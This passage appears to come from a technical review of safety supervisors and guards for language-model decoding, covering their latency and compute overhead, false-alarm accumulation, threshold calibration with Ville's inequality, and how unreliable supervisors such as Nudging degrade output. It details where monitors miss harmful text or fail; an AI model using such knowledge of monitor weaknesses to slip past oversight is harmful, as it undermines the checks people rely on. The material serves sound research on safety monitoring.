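The supervisor that Zhang and colleagues built for MARA reads this later state, and its acceptance ranks imply that k is at least 1.26. MARA therefore needs at least 26% more base-model passes than unsupervised decoding, however fast its classifier runs. In the 500-token example, this adds at least 2.6 seconds if the program tries candidates one after another. Processing several candidates in parallel would shorten the wait but not save computation. In the worst case, with a limit of 40 candidates, a single position could need 39 extra passes, which would add 0.78 seconds.

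A sparse schedule does little to reduce this overhead unless it also leads to fewer rejections. The table compares the three arrangements for the illustrative 500-token response, assuming 0.5 ms for the small classifier. The last two columns assume that the supervisor rejects 40 candidates and that the sparse schedule catches all of them.

| Total time in seconds | Dense, no rejections | 20% checked, no rejections | Dense, 40 rejections | 20% checked, same 40 rejections |
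|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supervisor, blocking | 20.0 | 12.0 | 20.8 | 12.8 |
| Separate supervisor, one token behind | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Classifier on the base model's states | 10.25 | 10.05 | 11.07 | 10.87 |

Skipping checks saves much time only with the blocking supervisor. With a classifier on the base model's states, skipping 80% of positions saves 0.2 seconds in both cases and doesn't reduce the 0.8 seconds spent on wasted base-model passes.

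### PGuard's measured overhead

In *PGuard*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a classifier of this kind inside SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models. PGuard, developed at Alibaba, computes risk scores from the internal states of three layers of the base model. It does not choose among candidates, so it never causes a wasted pass. The stateless version scores each token separately. Two other versions also use a running summary of earlier tokens, computed with moving averages in one and a small recurrent network in the other.

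The researchers compared each version with the unguarded base model on the same machine, using eight simultaneous requests, prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and responses of 512 tokens. On the largest base model, with 122 billion parameters, PGuard reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 0.82% to 2.26%. Across all three base models, the wait for the first token rose by at most 3.56% and the time per later token by at most 3.07%.

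Differences of about one percentage point are hard to interpret here. In one configuration with a 35-billion-parameter base model, the guarded system was about 0.9% faster than the unguarded one, a speedup the guard could not have caused. For the recurrent version with 4,096-token prompts, the paper gives two sets of results under the same stated conditions, and they differ by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. Reading the overhead as a few percent is safer than relying on the decimals.

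Before optimisation, PGuard reduced output by 2.42–3.67% in the stateless version and by 4.55–5.28% in the moving-average version. In the recurrent version, the largest improvement came from copying scores off the GPU without making the base model wait, which cut the loss in output from 2.9–4.1% to 1.2–1.8%. Scoring only at intervals then cut it to about 1%. In the stateless version, scoring at intervals reduced the loss by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Before checking less often, an operator with a slow guard should therefore look for places where the base model waits unnecessarily.

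### Skipped tokens still have to be read

A separate supervisor must process every token, including those it does not check. Its verdict at token 50 depends on the previous 49 tokens, so it must compute its own keys and values for all of them. If it checks every fifth token, each check must process five new tokens.

The supervisor can read those five tokens in one pass because the base model has already written them. HaloGuard's timings suggest that reading five tokens takes little longer than reading one, since processing one token from each of 64 responses took only 6.7% longer than processing a single token. The 12-second estimate for the sparse blocking schedule is therefore still roughly right on a GPU with spare capacity.

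Sparse checks do not reduce the arithmetic in the same way. A supervisor with 4 billion parameters does about 8 billion operations per token, so reading 500 tokens takes about 4 trillion operations, whether it gives 500 verdicts or 100. On a busy GPU, where the amount of arithmetic limits the speed, sparse checks would save much less than the formula implies.

An irregular gate also makes the pauses uneven. After 200 skipped tokens, the supervisor has to process all 200 at the next check before it can return a result. It could instead process each token in the background and block the base model only at the chosen positions. This keeps the pauses short, but the supervisor still runs on every token, so the schedule saves waiting time but hardly any computation.

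Classifiers with a memory have the same limitation. When PGuard scores every tenth token, it skips about 90% of the scoring runs, but the two versions with a running summary still update that summary at every token. The stateless version has no summary, so it can skip tokens completely.

### Many responses on one GPU

Providers usually run many responses in one batch, and the GPU advances each of them by one token per step. Batching can cancel the time saved by a sparse blocking schedule if the program pauses the whole batch whenever any response needs a check. Suppose a batch has eight responses, and each needs a check at 20% of positions, independently of the others. At least one response then needs a check in 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, of the steps, so the 500-token responses take about 18.3 seconds instead of 12. With 64 responses, practically every step includes a check, and the total returns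 to 20 seconds.

A fixed interval avoids this problem if the program has the supervisor check all the responses at the same step. With an irregular gate, the program has to let the other responses continue while one waits. Lin and colleagues warn that a badly placed synchronisation point can stall the batch and delay it far longer than the guard's computation does.

Memory limits batch size, and a separate supervisor uses memory for its weights and its own record of every response. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take 1.6 GB for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters and 16 GB for one with 8 billion. PGuard's weights take 0.03 to 0.41 GiB per GPU, although its moving-average version also needs up to 2.69 GiB of temporary workspace.

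Memory the supervisor uses is unavailable for the base model's key-value cache, so the GPU can hold fewer or shorter conversations. The PGuard comparison may not show this effect, because the guarded and unguarded systems reserved the same share of GPU memory, 90% in the stateless tests and 80% in the others. An unguarded system could normally use the larger share, and a test with eight requests may not fill the cache in either case.

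Lin and colleagues also compared guards on a GPU running at full capacity, where adding a large separate guard model raised the serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the base model alone. The recurrent version of PGuard raised it by 3.6% on text, and earlier classifiers that read the base model's states raised it by 4% to 18%. A separate guard running one token behind can therefore add no delay while the GPU has spare capacity but more than double the serving cost once the GPU is full.

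### Overhead figures from AI companies

OpenAI's checks are known mainly in outline. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about safety policies, assesses. The company sometimes runs the reasoner asynchronously to limit delay. It also monitors tool use by its Astra model and says this takes significant compute.

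Sharma and colleagues estimated that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. They based this on Anthropic's prices per token and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, assuming that the classifiers read finished responses rather than a stream. One pass over a finished response takes less computation than a separate pass for every token, so the estimate is probably too low for classifiers that check a response as it appears.

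The average input in that sample was 19,323 tokens long, and the average response was 607. One classifier read the input and the other read the response, so about 97% of the tokens they read came from inputs. Both classifiers were built on the same model, so by this accounting the output classifier accounts for only about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points, and checking fewer response tokens would have saved almost nothing.

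In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the input classifier with one that reads the response together with the prompt, checking new tokens in batches as the base model writes them. This resisted attacks better but used more computation, so they screened all traffic with a classifier that used less and sent only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive one. In the final version, a linear probe on the base model's internal states does the screening.

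| Anthropic's classifier system | Share of traffic sent to the second stage | Compute relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate input and output classifiers | No second stage | 100% |
| One classifier for prompt and response | No second stage | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a separate classifier | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

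The last column compares each supervisor's compute with that of an earlier supervisor, not the base model, so the final system's 3.5% is not the compute it adds to running Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% if the system runs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. Anthropic tested the system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which takes less compute to run, so the same classifier computation would be a larger share of the total.

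Selective checking also explains only part of the fall from 150% to 27.8%, which is a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues attribute a factor of 3 to the updated second-stage classifier alone, including more efficient serving, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the two-stage design.

Screening whole exchanges avoids the reading overhead that limits sparse checks within a response, because the second model reads only the exchanges that the probe escalates. Other systems use the same design. Lin and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini escalate less than 10% of traffic, and that PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses to a set of ordinary requests. When the probe does escalate an exchange, however, the second model must read the prompt and everything written so far before it can return a verdict. With a prompt of 19,000 tokens, this could cause a noticeable pause unless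 the base model keeps writing in the meantime.

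## Setting the rejection threshold

Under dense supervision, the supervisor scores a good response hundreds of times, and a single score that wrongly falls below the rejection threshold can change the text.

### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a supervisor wrongly rejects a harmless token once in 1,000 checks, and its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

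1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This comes to 39% for 500 checks and 2.5% for 25, so an operator who checks every twentieth token of a 500-token response would disturb far fewer good responses than one who checks every token with the same supervisor.

Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring checks cover almost the same text, so these figures are only a guide. False alarms would affect 0.1% of responses if errors always occurred at all 500 checks of a response together, and 50% if no response had more than one error. The operator therefore has to count the good responses that a schedule disturbs, because the error rate per check doesn't determine that number.

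In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. As a chance baseline, they calculated that flagging about one token in 10,000 at random would raise an alarm on about 5% of healthy responses. Their trained monitors flagged a larger share of tokens late in long healthy responses than early on, so a longer response can have a higher false-alarm rate per check as well as more checks.

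Safety guards show a similar problem even when they check only at the ends of sentences. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, counted a safe response as a false positive if a guard flagged it at any sentence. On their own test set, which includes models' reasoning as well as their answers, LlamaGuard3-8B wrongly flagged 59.41% of safe responses and Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen 45.39%. Both guards did well when they judged only finished responses, with F1 scores of 91.8% and 95.3%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

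Repeated checking is probably not the only cause, because both guards are designed for complete responses and may misclassify unfinished ones. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, which is designed for unfinished text, wrongly flagged 12.59% on the same test set.

### How value-filtered decoding works

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, applies a hard filter with threshold c to the estimated value. At each position, the program draws one token and writes it if it passes. If the token fails, the program draws up to 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest estimate if all 40 fail.

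The first draw is an ordinary sample from the base model, so if every first draw passes, the response is exactly what the base model would have written.

The optimisation problem it solves is to stay as close as possible to the base model's distribution P, measured by KL divergence, without writing any token whose value is below c. With P′ as the hard filter and Z as the total probability of the tokens that pass, every permitted next-token distribution q satisfies

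KL(q ‖ P) = KL(q ‖ P′) + log(1/Z)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q equals P′. The hard filter is therefore the best choice, and log(1/Z) is the smallest possible departure from the base model. When every candidate passes, log(1/Z) is zero.

If the values are exact, the filtered model is also at least as likely as the base model to give a safe response to every prompt. Removing the candidates with the lowest values can't lower the average value at a given token. Because the filter also affects every later token, Einbinder and colleagues prove the result by working backwards from the complete response, whose value filtering can no longer change. One token earlier, the filter keeps only the better endings, so the chance of a safe ending is at least as high as without it. The same argument applies to each earlier token, back to the prompt.

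By the same argument, the true value stays at or above c throughout the response, as long as some candidate always passes. Every token the filter accepts has a value of at least c if the base model finishes alone, and continued filtering can only raise that value.

Even with exact values, the program would intervene late if the threshold were very low. Once the value has fallen to 0.05, 19 out of 20 continuations by the base model end badly, and the program may fail to find a good one among 40 draws. With a higher threshold, the program intervenes while safe continuations are still common, but it also changes more responses that would have recovered without help.

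### A limit on unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's response would have been safe but its value falls below c at some token along the way. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens:

P(value ever below c | safe response) ≤ c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

Here p is the chance that the base model answers a given prompt safely, so (1 − p)/p is the odds of an unsafe response. The average is over the prompts that the safe responses answer.

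The proof follows how the odds of an unsafe ending change as the text grows. With V as the current value, it divides the current odds by the odds at the start:

S = [(1 − V)/V] ÷ [(1 − p)/p]

S starts at 1. By Bayes' rule, it equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses to the prompt, divided by its probability among safe ones, so it rises when the text becomes more typical of unsafe responses.

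Among safe responses, S is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. For example, suppose a prompt has p = 0.9 and two possible first tokens. Token A has probability 0.9 and leads to a value of 0.95, while token B has probability 0.1 and leads to a value of 0.45. S starts at 1, then falls to 0.47 after A or rises to 11 after B. Of the safe responses, 95% begin with A and 5% with B, so the average of S after the first token is 0.95 × 0.47 + 0.05 × 11 = 1.

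Ville's inequality limits how often such a quantity becomes large. A gambler who starts with 1 coin in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1/m chance of ever holding m coins, no matter how many rounds are played. To see why, suppose every gambler stops on reaching m coins. The game is still fair, so the average holding stays at 1. If more than 1/m of the gamblers had reached m, their coins alone would push the average above 1.

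The value falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p). For prompts whose responses are safe 90% of the time, this level is 9 when c is 0.5, so at most 11.1% (1/9) of safe responses ever fall below the threshold. When c is 0.2, the level is 36 and the limit is 2.8%. In the two-token example, a threshold of 0.5 rejects the 5% of safe responses that begin with B, within the 11.1% limit.

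A simple count gives the same limits. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. By the definition of the value, more than half of the responses whose value ever falls below 0.5 will end unsafe, counting from the moment each first does so. Since only 100 responses are unsafe, this group can contain at most 100 safe ones, or 11.1% of the 900. With c at 0.2, the group has at least four unsafe responses for every safe one, so it can contain at most 25 safe ones, or 2.8%.

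More checks do not change the limit, because they do not create more unsafe responses. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same property of Ville's inequality to decide how many complete responses to sample, and its analysis adds no penalty for testing after every response.

Prompts that the model usually answers safely contribute more of the safe responses, and with this weighting the average in the formula equals the overall share of unsafe responses divided by the overall share of safe ones. An operator needs only that ratio to calculate the average. If 86% of responses are safe, the limit at c = 0.5 is 16.3%, and if 79% are safe, it is 26.6%. The limit reaches 100% when c equals the overall share of safe responses, so it is of no use for stricter thresholds.

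### Why learned values break the limit

Unlike the exact value, a real supervisor's estimate has errors that can accumulate over a response. Suppose a response has a true value of 0.95 throughout, but the estimate has an independent 0.1% chance of falling below the threshold at each token. Over 500 tokens, the filter would intervene on 39% of such responses, regardless of the rate the formula gives.

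The estimates of Einbinder and colleagues ranked responses well but were less accurate as probabilities. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between the predicted chance of safety and the observed frequency, was 0.13 to 0.20, depending on the dataset and the part of the response.

Correcting the probabilities is not enough to restore the limit. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) tested this in *E-valuator* on AI agents, where a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded. They adjusted a supervisor's scores to match observed success rates, but false alarms could still exceed the target. Calibrated scores are right on average over all runs with the same score, but the counting argument holds only if they are also right for the runs crossing the threshold for the first time. A noisy supervisor may have flagged many of those runs by mistake.

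Sadhuka and colleagues also learned the likelihood ratio S from data and applied a threshold based on Ville's inequality. On one question-answering dataset with a target of 40%, this method falsely stopped 41% of successful runs, compared with 60% using the supervisor's raw scores. The 41% is only slightly above the target, but the method also missed its target on a second dataset.

### Calibrating on held-out safe responses

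An operator can control false alarms without exact values by measuring them on responses known to be safe. Einbinder and colleagues have the base model write these responses without the filter, score every token and record the lowest estimate in each response. The filter would have intervened in a response exactly when its lowest estimate is below the threshold c. The operator chooses a target rate α for unnecessary interventions and sets c as high as that target allows, with a small correction for the limited sample.

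The calibration set for HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, had about 860 safe responses. For a 5% target, the threshold is the 43rd lowest of the 860 recorded minimums. A new safe response is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that its minimum falls below the threshold is at most 43/861, just under 5%.

The procedure works with any estimator because it makes no assumption about how the errors arise. Each minimum already reflects the length of the response, the number of checks and the correlation between them. A poor estimator only lowers the threshold and weakens the filter.

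A threshold calibrated for one schedule therefore does not suit another. The lowest of 25 scores from a response is usually higher than the lowest of 500, so a sparse schedule can use a higher threshold for the same rate of unnecessary interventions. If a comparison gave both schedules the same threshold, the sparse one would make fewer unnecessary interventions, but it would also catch fewer problems than it could with a higher threshold.

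The guarantee has limits:

- **It holds on average over possible calibration sets**, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too high. Sadhuka and colleagues give a stricter version that meets the target with a chosen confidence. With a 5% target and 95% confidence, it needs at least 59 successful runs, and with a 1% target it needs 299. With fewer, it never raises an alarm.
- **It assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts.** De Negri and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate and measured 4.5% to 5.6% on new prompts from the same sources. On two unfamiliar sources the rate fell below 1%, but some monitors also gave much less early warning there. On other material, the rate could just as well rise.
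- **It is an average over responses of all lengths**, so long responses may suffer more than their share of false alarms.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested single calibrated thresholds on mathematical solutions and two sets of harmful conversations. Both the average and the high-confidence versions kept false alarms within the target. A version of E-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded false-alarm targets of 5% and 10% with one base model.

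Researchers disagree about how much a single threshold loses by ignoring earlier scores. Sadhuka and colleagues found that, at the 40% target on the same question-answering dataset, a calibrated threshold caught 36% of failing runs when applied to raw scores and 78% when applied to the learned ratio. Schirmer and colleagues found the two approaches about equally good on mathematics, with the single threshold raising alarms earlier. But they measured delay only on the failures each monitor caught, which can make a monitor look faster than it is if it misses the slow or difficult ones.

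The supervisor's quality mattered more in the harmful-content tests. A guard trained for token-level detection on similar data caught nearly all unsafe responses, while Llama Guard, which was not trained for that task, stayed below 80% on the other dataset. Calibration controlled false alarms in both cases but couldn't add information missing from the supervisor's scores.

### What different targets achieved

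Einbinder and colleagues used three base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-4-E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the target on all three datasets. On HH-RLHF, 84% of responses were harmless without supervision.

| Target α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to base model's response | Fallback rate | Tokens per second |
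|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% | 44.7 |

A 5% target preserved most of the base model's text but gave no measurable safety benefit. On BeaverTails, even with a 25% target, harmlessness stayed at about 86%, the level without supervision. Clear gains on HH-RLHF required accepting changes to at least a quarter of the safe responses.

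At 5%, the filter seems to detect most unsafe responses but fail to make them safe overall. It changed 16.8% of all responses. If it changed 5% of the safe ones, those account for about 4 percentage points, leaving about 13 for unsafe responses, which made up 16% of the total. The filter would then have intervened on roughly four in five unsafe responses. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different samples, but BeaverTails gives a similar one. A likely explanation for the weak result is that a low threshold accepts replacements that are likely to lead to unsafe responses.

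Raising the target from 65% to 85% did not further improve harmlessness, but it reduced speed by 22% and raised the fallback rate to 68%, compared with at most 9.5% in every other setting. Varying the number of candidates from 10 to 80 had no clear effect on harmlessness or helpfulness.

### Comparison with other steering methods

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS (the additive score), controlled decoding (the exponential tilt) and CARDS, which was designed to accept or reject whole segments but here worked token by token. All used the same value estimator, so the differences come from the selection rules and their settings.

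The filter's responses were the most similar to the base model's at a given level of safety. Einbinder and colleagues measured similarity by turning each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. At a given level of safety, the filter was about as helpful as the other methods, and sometimes more helpful, on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but it was no more helpful on PKU-SafeRLHF. The four methods used similar amounts of computation, though the filter and CARDS slowed slightly at their strongest settings.

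The researchers also divided the HH-RLHF results by whether the base model's own response was safe. When it was safe, the other methods lowered safety, helpfulness and similarity, while the filter caused no significant loss. When it was unsafe, all the methods performed about equally well, so the filter's advantage comes from leaving good responses alone.

Part of this advantage may come from how the methods use random draws. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever it passes, so a response with no rejections is identical to the base model's. The other methods changed every response, even at settings that hardly steer the model. With λ at 0.2, controlled decoding alters the relative probability of two tokens by at most 22%, but it draws 40 candidates and then samples again among them, so its text would differ from the base model's even with no steering. ARGS always takes the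 top-scoring token, so with a tiny weight it is close to greedy decoding, which also differs from a sampled response.

The same issue affects the split by safety. If the unsupervised model again answers only the prompts it first answered safely, some of the new answers will be unsafe by chance. A second unsupervised sample would show how much of the other methods' loss comes from resampling the text and how much from steering it.

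Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct supplied the safety labels for training the value estimator and also judged the final responses for safety and helpfulness. The estimator may therefore have learned quirks in how that model labels safety. This affects the absolute safety figures more than the comparison between methods, since every method used the same estimator. After refining the judge's instructions through manual inspection, the researchers checked 280 of its safety labels by hand and agreed with 256 (91.4%).

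The helpfulness scores need similar care because the judge's instructions count compliance with a criminal request as helpful and a moral refusal as unhelpful. On harmful prompts, some of the fall in helpfulness therefore comes from the filter preventing compliance, as intended.

### How a hard filter responds to errors

A hard filter uses only which side of the threshold a score falls on, so an error in the score changes the filter's output only if it moves a token across the threshold. An exponential tilt uses the score itself, so any error that differs between tokens changes their probabilities.

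Einbinder and colleagues calculated the worst case for both rules when every estimate may be wrong by up to η. They measured the damage by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any group of tokens. For the tilt, it is at most

tanh(λη/2)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. For the filter, it depends on how much probability lies on tokens within η of the threshold. The locked-car example, with values of 0.30, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 and a threshold of 0.7, shows the contrast.

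| Largest error in any value | Hard filter (c = 0.7) | Tilt (λ = 2), at most | Tilt (λ = 10), at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.64 |

An error of 0.05 doesn't affect the filter because it can't move any token across the threshold. An error of 0.15 can push "ask" from 0.80 to 0.65, and the filter then removes a good word that the decoder should have written 42% of the time. Errors therefore affect a hard filter mainly when many values lie close to the threshold.

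The researchers also analyse a simple model in which every error pushes a score towards the wrong side of the threshold. They prove that, in this model, the filter chooses tokens with a higher average true value than the tilt, provided that neither rule meets certain unfavourable conditions near the threshold. Part of this advantage exists before any error occurs, because the filter's requirement is stricter and applies to every token, not just to the average. In four of the five distributions they simulated, the filter's lead narrowed when the error increased from 0.05 to 0.20.

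A test on real prompts compared the filter with controlled decoding at λ = 0.2 on three datasets, with random noise added to the value estimates at each token. The five noise levels ranged from zero to twice the normal variation of the estimates within a response. The filter produced more harmless responses in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level.

| Harmless responses | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, most noise |
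|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter was safer than controlled decoding without noise, but its safety fell more on two of the three datasets as noise increased. Controlled decoding had a smaller safety gain to lose, since λ = 0.2 was the mildest setting tested and its PKU-SafeRLHF result was only 3.5 points above the unsupervised model's 76%. The test supports the claim that the filter remains safer with noisy estimates, but not that noise affects it less.

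The noise results cover only harmlessness. Fresh noise at every token is the kind of error most likely to accumulate into false alarms, and a threshold calibrated without the noise no longer guarantees its target rate. The filter may therefore have stayed safe partly by rewriting many more responses that needed no change.

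## How an unreliable supervisor damages the output

A calibrated threshold limits how many good responses a supervisor disturbs, but not the harm to each one, since a single wrong replacement can spoil the rest of the response.

### From one wrong token to many

*LoopCD* (2026) gives an example of the first step. This decoding method compares a stronger and a weaker prediction for each token and penalises tokens that are more probable under the weaker one. In one arithmetic problem, greedy decoding correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129. After the 1, the digit 2 was the most probable token under both predictions, but its probability was slightly higher under the weaker one. The method therefore penalised the 2 and wrote a comma, and the answer became 1,293. Such reversals on easy tokens were rare, at 0.82%. The method changed the first token in about 1.2% of responses, and in one of these a correct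 solution became wrong.

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) illustrates how one bad intervention can lead to more. A supervisor supplies a plus sign where the solution needs a minus sign. The base model then has to continue a calculation that makes little sense, and it becomes less certain of each following token. Because the program calls the supervisor whenever the base model is uncertain, the mistake leads to more calls to the same supervisor. In the illustration, this supervisor intervenes at 28% of tokens and the answer is wrong, whereas a reliable supervisor intervenes at only 12% and the answer is right.

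The supervisor may also be worse at repairing the text than it was at judging the original token. The evidence comes from training, where a teacher model scores text that a student model wrote, so it applies to decoding only by analogy. In an example from *PIVOT* (2026), the student makes an early error, and the teacher's predictions then repeatedly split between words that begin a correction, such as "Wait", and words that carry on, such as "So". *SOD* (2026) argues that a teacher can handle one error because its training included similar ones, but that several errors together form a context that was very rare in its training. If each kind of error appears in 5% of the teacher's training contexts, three independent kinds would appear together in about 0.01%. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

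Reward models trained only on finished responses, like the one in ARGS, can be unreliable when scoring unfinished text. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) warns of this weakness, and *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) describes these scores as potentially arbitrary.

### Nudging, and where it fails

In Nudging, a method by Fei and colleagues, a small aligned model takes over whenever the base model's top probability is too low. The small model generates up to 16 tokens. If it finishes its answer within that limit, the program keeps all the tokens and ends the response. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word. The small model, as supervisor, therefore determines when the response ends as well as what to write at uncertain points.

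The program takes a whole word because single tokens caused errors. On maths problems, the small Llama-2 model usually began with "Sure", which the base model turned into "Surely", and the answers got worse. *When to Ensemble* (2025) found a related problem in systems that combine several models' probabilities at every token. The models divide words into tokens differently, and the resulting errors accumulate in long reasoning.

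Fei and colleagues chose the base model's uncertainty as the trigger after comparing pretrained models with their aligned versions. They looked for positions where the aligned model's top-ranked token was not among the base model's top three. A threshold of 0.5 selected only 11% of all tokens but included over 80% of these positions.

The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

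| Model family | Large base model alone | Small aligned model alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

Nudging beat both of its component models on average in all three families and came close to or surpassed the large aligned model. With cached text, the Llama-2 pair ran at 0.87 times the speed of the base model alone. Results were similar for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

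Part of the gain may come from format. In one printed example, Llama-2-70B answers the question and then starts writing new ones. Because the evaluation of maths problems takes the last number in the response, a supervisor that stops the response in time can raise the score without improving the reasoning. But format is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the two Gemma-2 models scored 6.7% and 4.7% alone and 86% together.

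The method did not help when the large model was weaker than the small one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the aligned Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 73.3% alone. When it nudged the 70-billion-parameter base model, which scored 39.7% alone, the pair reached 68.5%, which is worse than the small model by itself. Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's extensive training after pretraining, which improved the small model's maths as well as its behaviour.

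A single inserted word can also spoil an answer. Asked for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, Gemma-2-27B without nudging made a clumsy attempt that used "youthful" and "yippee". With nudging, it wrote "You are a helpful assistant", which repeats the system prompt and ignores the rule.

### Higher intervention rates and worse results

Gan and colleagues tested the Nudging rule more widely, on six benchmarks with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The same base model could improve greatly with one supervisor and get worse with another. When a small Qwen model supervised a larger Qwen model, performance fell on all six benchmarks.

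Pairs with more interventions also tended to score lower. The correlation was statistically significant on the GSM8K, TruthfulQA (factual accuracy) and XSTest (safety prompts) benchmarks. As a rough guide, results were worse when the supervisor intervened at more than 20% of tokens.

With nine pairs of models, a correlation must be at least about 0.67 to reach significance. The base models also vary in ability across pairs, so a comparison that holds the base model fixed is more informative. The table shows Gemma-2-9B with two different supervisors on the full test sets.

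| Benchmark | Llama supervisor: intervention rate | Llama supervisor: score | Qwen supervisor: intervention rate | Qwen supervisor: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0% | 0.59 | 23.5% | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | 16.6% | 0.48 | 30.9% | 0.44 |
| XSTest | 22.9% | 0.90 | 35.4% | 0.47 |

The supervisor that intervened more did worse each time, although the difference on TruthfulQA is within the margin of error. The Llama supervisor scored 0.90 at a rate of 22.9%, so 20% is not a hard limit.

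To test whether mismatched vocabularies could be the cause, Gan and colleagues measured how often the supervisor's chosen token was among the base model's 50 most probable tokens. They found no significant correlation between this rate and performance, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Does capping interventions help?

When Gan and colleagues rejected all of the supervisor's suggestions once the intervention rate passed 15%, accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems fell for all four pairs they tested. This suggests that frequent intervention did not cause the poor results. The last column gives the results of BlendIn, their own method.

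| Supervisor → base model | Nudging | Capped at 15% | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen → Llama | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Gan and colleagues conclude that a high rate is a symptom of bad suggestions, not the cause of bad results. Results dropped in all four pairs, though the smallest drop was two problems out of 100, so the suggestions that the cap removed were probably useful on balance.

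However, the test does not rule out a cascade. The supervisor might make a mistake early and then supply several words that partly repair it. A cap would keep the mistake and remove the repairs, so accuracy would fall even though the first intervention caused the damage. A hard problem could also make the base model uncertain from the start, which would produce many interventions and a low score without any cascade.

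The Llama → Gemma pair had the largest drop, even though its average intervention rate was already below 15%. This may be because uncertainty is concentrated at the start of a response. If the program calculates the rate from the tokens written so far, three interventions in the first ten tokens would exceed the cap, and the program would then reject needed interventions.

To test for a cascade directly, a researcher could take a response up to its first intervention, continue it once with the supervisor's word and once with the base model's, and count the later interventions in each version. If the supervisor's wrong words led to more interventions than the base model's words at the same positions, that would be evidence of a cascade.

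An operator can still use the intervention rate as a quick warning. Measuring it requires no labelled answers, and about 100 prompts give a usable estimate. If the rate is high, the operator should test a different supervisor before limiting the current one.

### Blending the two models

BlendIn replaces Nudging's all-or-nothing choice with a weighted average. When the base model's top probability is below 0.4, the program combines the two models' probabilities for each token v and writes the token with the highest total:

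P_blend(v) = α × P_supervisor(v) + (1 − α) × P_base(v)

The weight α depends on how confident each model is:

α = s / (b + s) + 0.1 × P_base(supervisor's top token)

Here s and b are the top probabilities of the supervisor and the base model, and the program caps α at 1. The last term gives the supervisor slightly more weight when the base model also assigns a reasonable probability to the supervisor's suggestion.

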